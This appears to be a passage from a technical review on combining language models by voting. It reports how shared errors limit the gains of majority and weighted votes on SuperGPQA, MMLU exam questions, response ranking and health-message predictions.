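Ali's gains were small largely because the models often erred on the same questions. If two models erred independently, the share of questions that the weaker one got right and the stronger one got wrong would equal the weaker one's accuracy times the stronger one's error rate. Ali's *adjusted correlation* measures how far the actual share falls below this. It is 0 if the models are independent and 1 if the weaker model is never right where the stronger one is wrong.

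On SuperGPQA, the adjusted correlation ranged from 0.48 to 0.78, so shared errors removed between about half and nearly four fifths of the cases in which a weaker model could have corrected a stronger one. For the best two models, the adjusted correlation was 0.66. The second model could correct the best one on about 7% of the questions, compared with 21% if their errors had been independent. A perfect judge who picked the right model whenever either was right would reach about 76% accuracy, compared with 90% if errors were independent. The actual vote reached 70.8%.

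The ordinary correlation between two models' correctness ranged from 0.37 to 0.71. For comparison, voters of competence 0.9 who answer two-option questions are sure to gain from majority voting in a large group only if the correlation is below about 0.2.

A model's repeated answers depend on one another even more. The best model was right 66.1% of the time with one answer and 69.0% when it gave the most frequent of 24 answers. If the 24 answers had been independent, the most frequent one would have been right about 94% of the time even on two-option questions, where voting helps least. A model that misunderstands a question tends to repeat the mistake, so asking it again adds little.

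### Weights for language models without an answer key

Ai and colleagues tested their log-odds weights for several options on three tasks. In the first, models judged which of two responses to a request was better. In the second, they answered questions from MMLU, a large set of exam questions with four options. In the third, they predicted whether women in an Indian health programme would listen to the next recorded message, given each woman's record over the previous ten weeks.

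The main group had one model from each of four families. Two methods were used to set the weights without correct answers. One finds the accuracies that best explain how often each pair of models agrees. The other combines the models' answers and then scores each model against the result. The main group was equally accurate with either method. The table uses the first method for the larger group of eight, which adds a weaker model from each family.

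| Task | Best single model of the four | Simple majority of four | Weighted vote of four | Simple majority of eight | Weighted vote of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better response | 73.1% | 72.2% | 73.7% | 70.2% | 72.4% |
| Exam questions | 91.0% | 89.3% | 90.4% | 87.2% | 88.5% |
| Health messages | 85.3% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 84.4% | 85.1% |

Adding the four weaker models lowered the accuracy of the simple majority on every task, by up to 2.1 points. Weighting recovered part of the loss. On the exam questions, the weighted vote of all eight models was still less accurate than a simple majority of the best four.

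The weighted vote also lost accuracy when the weaker models joined. This cannot happen with independent voters and correct weights, so the loss must come from shared errors, errors in the estimated weights, or both.

Independent voters would have gained much more from pooling their votes. In a simulation by Ai and colleagues, four independent models with accuracies of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 answered questions with four options. A simple majority was right 92.6% of the time and the best weighted vote 94.9%, both better than the best model alone. On the real exam questions, two of the models were right about 91% and 89% of the time, and neither voting method matched the better one.

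The health predictions show the same loss. Two of the four models were each right about 85% of the time. If they were independent, adding a third independent model that was right 70% of the time would give a majority that was right 90% of the time. The actual majority of the four was right only 85.2% of the time. All four models used the same ten weeks of records, so voting could not add information missing from those records.

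Ai and colleagues also tested all 16 groups with one model from each family on each of the three tasks. The weights based on pairwise agreement beat a simple majority in 47 of the 48 cases. The gains were largest when the models were very unequal. One group of three weak models and one strong one predicted 70.1% of the health outcomes correctly by simple majority and 84.3% with these weights.

For the same group, the method that scores each model against the combined answers reached only 68.5%, below the simple majority, probably because a good model gets a low score when it disagrees with a mostly weak group. The two methods worked equally well on four strong models but differed by almost 16 points on this group with poor voters, where weighting matters most.

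None of these models was trying to mislead the group. Signed weights brought much larger gains in Stan and Napoletano's councils, which did include saboteurs.

### When several models choose the same wrong answer

At least two of the four main models chose the same wrong option on 13,886 of the exam questions (12.6%). Two of the models were right 91% and 89% of the time. Even if the other two were right only 70% of the time, independent errors spread evenly over the wrong options would produce such a match on at most about 7% of the questions.

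These shared errors cause most of the simple majority's mistakes, and correcting them accounts for most of the improvement from weighting. When two of four votes go to the same wrong option, the correct option can get at most two, so a simple majority can be right only by winning a coin toss after a tie. It was right on 17.2% of these questions, so about a third of them were ties. The weighted vote was right on 24.8%, which is about 70% of the ties if it was right only on ties.

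Across all the exam questions, the weighted vote corrected 1,821 of the simple majority's errors but got 659 questions wrong that the majority had right, a net gain of 1,162. About 1,050 of that gain came from the questions with a shared wrong answer. On the other two thirds of those questions, the wrong option had more votes than the right one, and weights based on each model's overall accuracy could do little to correct this.
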